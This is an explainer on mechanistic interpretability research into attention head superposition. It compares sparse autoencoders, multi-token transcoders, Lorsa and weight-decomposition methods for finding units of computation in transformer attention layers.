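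Researchers have produced similar arrangements in toy models. According to He and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers constructed a case in which two heads hold five known behaviours. As in the example above, what the model copied from an earlier token had to depend on the current token, which a single OV circuit can't achieve. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that a similar pressure exists even when the current token never changes, if the right output depends on a nonlinear combination of several earlier tokens. It tests this with a one-layer model without MLPs.

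A reader commenting on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* objects that the researchers may have misunderstood the model's algorithm. The claim that a behaviour is spread over several heads assumes that the researchers have divided the task into behaviours the same way the model does. If the model divides it differently, each head may be doing something simple that the researchers haven't thought of.

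### Does it happen in real models?

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, so that they are hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together. They say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

In *Progress on Attention*, an earlier report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues sound more confident. They describe "significant evidence of attention superposition", though they ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. They trained multi-token transcoders, networks that imitate an attention layer using learned features. Each feature moves information with its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted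 features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent relation.

These statements are compatible, because a comparison between two networks can suggest that behaviours are shared without identifying any particular shared behaviour. The result of the comparison could also have other explanations. One is that a mix of patterns is more flexible than any single pattern, since it can subtract one head's attention from another's. Many of the learned features did something like this, with positive attention to the current token and negative attention to the previous one. Another is that a mix helps when several heads do the same thing, which is redundancy rather than superposition.

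According to He and colleagues, about 25 percent of the units they extracted from attention layers are spread over several heads. One of these units performs induction only for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M contribute to it almost equally. But both heads also show induction when examined separately, so this unit doesn't meet the standard Luger and colleagues set.

Bushnaq and colleagues published a more detailed case of heads sharing a behaviour. They divided a small model's weights into pieces and found two in layer 1 that raise the attention scores of recent tokens in several heads at once, one through the queries and one through the keys. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query pieces had no noticeable effect. The heads' OV circuits mostly read from different parts of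 the residual stream, so the heads together may carry more information about recent tokens than one head could.

However, a standard score would identify head 1.1 as a previous-token head, because it puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. The head also attends to punctuation and line breaks further back, through a different key piece that again acts in most of the layer's heads. Heads in this layer therefore have several behaviours, each of which involves several heads.

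### Replacing the head as the unit

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones. The three main proposals all describe an attention layer in terms of thousands of small units, only a few of which are active at any position.

| Unit | Where its attention pattern comes from | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on attention outputs | the heads attend as usual, and the SAE sees only the result | why the heads attended there |
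| Feature of a multi-token transcoder | a fixed mix of the heads' own patterns | why those patterns formed |
| Head of a low-rank sparse attention layer (Lorsa) | new query and key weights, shared within groups of units | whether units in a group are independent |

All three can separate the behaviours of a polysemantic head if the head writes them in different directions. They can also recombine a behaviour split across several heads, because the heads' outputs add up to a single direction.

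SAEs are the easiest to train because they need only one position at a time. Kissane and colleagues used them for their survey of GPT-2 small. But an SAE feature has no fixed connection to particular heads, and it shows only where information arrives. A multi-token transcoder also shows where the information came from. Jermyn and colleagues found one feature that attends to items that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

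Lorsa replaces the attention layer with many more heads, each of which writes in only one direction. The output of one such head at position $i$ is

$$\left(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_v \cdot x_j\right) w_o$$

In a Lorsa head, the attention-weighted sum is a single number, which sets how strongly the head writes the fixed vector $w_o$. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 Lorsa heads, 64 of which are active at each token. Because Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, it can provide a QK circuit for a behaviour that the original model spreads over several heads.

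In a larger version of Lorsa for Llama 3.1 8B, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and another to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. But most Lorsa heads were inactive, and groups of 64 or 128 heads share their query and key weights, so it isn't clear that each can be understood separately. When He and colleagues looked for Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through queries or keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do, they found none.

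### Why copying gets split into many pieces

A unit that writes in a single direction works well for a behaviour such as "after *keep*, raise *mind*", but poorly for copying, because a copying head has to write something different for each token it copies. If the vocabulary contained only "red" and "fox", the OV table of a perfect copying head would be the identity matrix, which has rank 2. A unit with one output direction has rank 1, so reproducing the table takes at least two units, such as one that copies "red" and one that copies "fox".

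With a real vocabulary, the number of pieces can become very large. He and colleagues' Lorsa heads include separate heads for induction on "ve", last names and abbreviations, and for induction in Italian. Luger and colleagues argue that behaviours such as copying and continuing a sequence might be better understood as single units with many output directions.

Researchers can sometimes regroup the pieces. Jermyn and colleagues found that features for induction often use nearly the same mix of heads, so clustering features by that mix groups them together. The cluster sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between the two kinds of cluster they had expected, small ones for simple word associations and large ones for copying. There may therefore be no right number of directions to give each unit.

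They also tried to let training choose. In an earlier attempt, they trained a wide attention layer with ordinary heads and penalised each head by

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on $\beta$ make it cheaper to separate unrelated behaviours but keep copying in one piece. Suppose that every nonzero singular value is 1 and $\beta = 0.75$.

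| Behaviour | Penalty for one head | Penalty for 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 unrelated word associations | $(16 \times 16)^{0.75} = 64$ | $16 \times (1 \times 1)^{0.75} = 16$ |
| Copying that needs 16 directions to match and 16 to write | $(16 \times 16)^{0.75} = 64$ | $16 \times (16 \times 1)^{0.75} = 128$ |

Splitting the copying head is less efficient because each of the 16 smaller heads still needs the whole matching circuit. Some of the trained heads seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train. Jermyn and colleagues think the approach could probably still work.

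The QK side has a similar problem. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions, they couldn't match the originals closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads can't be approximated by rank-1 pieces at all. A head may still use only a few of its directions to favor one particular token over another. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examined heads that Pythia uses in the task with two names, and compared how much they attended to each token in a pair. By the end of training, fewer singular directions generally accounted for the difference than at the start.

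### A newer way to divide the weights

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. Each piece is active only when its feature is, and together the pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train their pieces partly on the whole model's final predictions, which is harder in a deep model.

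In GPT-2 small, the new method found a piece of head 3.0 that detects duplicate names and a piece of head 5.5 that performs induction. Both feed into a piece of head 8.6, an S-inhibition head. Wang and colleagues had assigned the same roles to the whole heads, but the method was not given those labels.

Cao and colleagues also compared their pieces with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B, the model was right 62 percent of the time with the new pieces and 20 percent with the older ones, which is no better than guessing. The new method also did clearly better on the only attention matrix in the comparison, which came from Qwen3-8B. However, the new method's pieces all have rank 1, so it would still split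 a copying head into many pieces.
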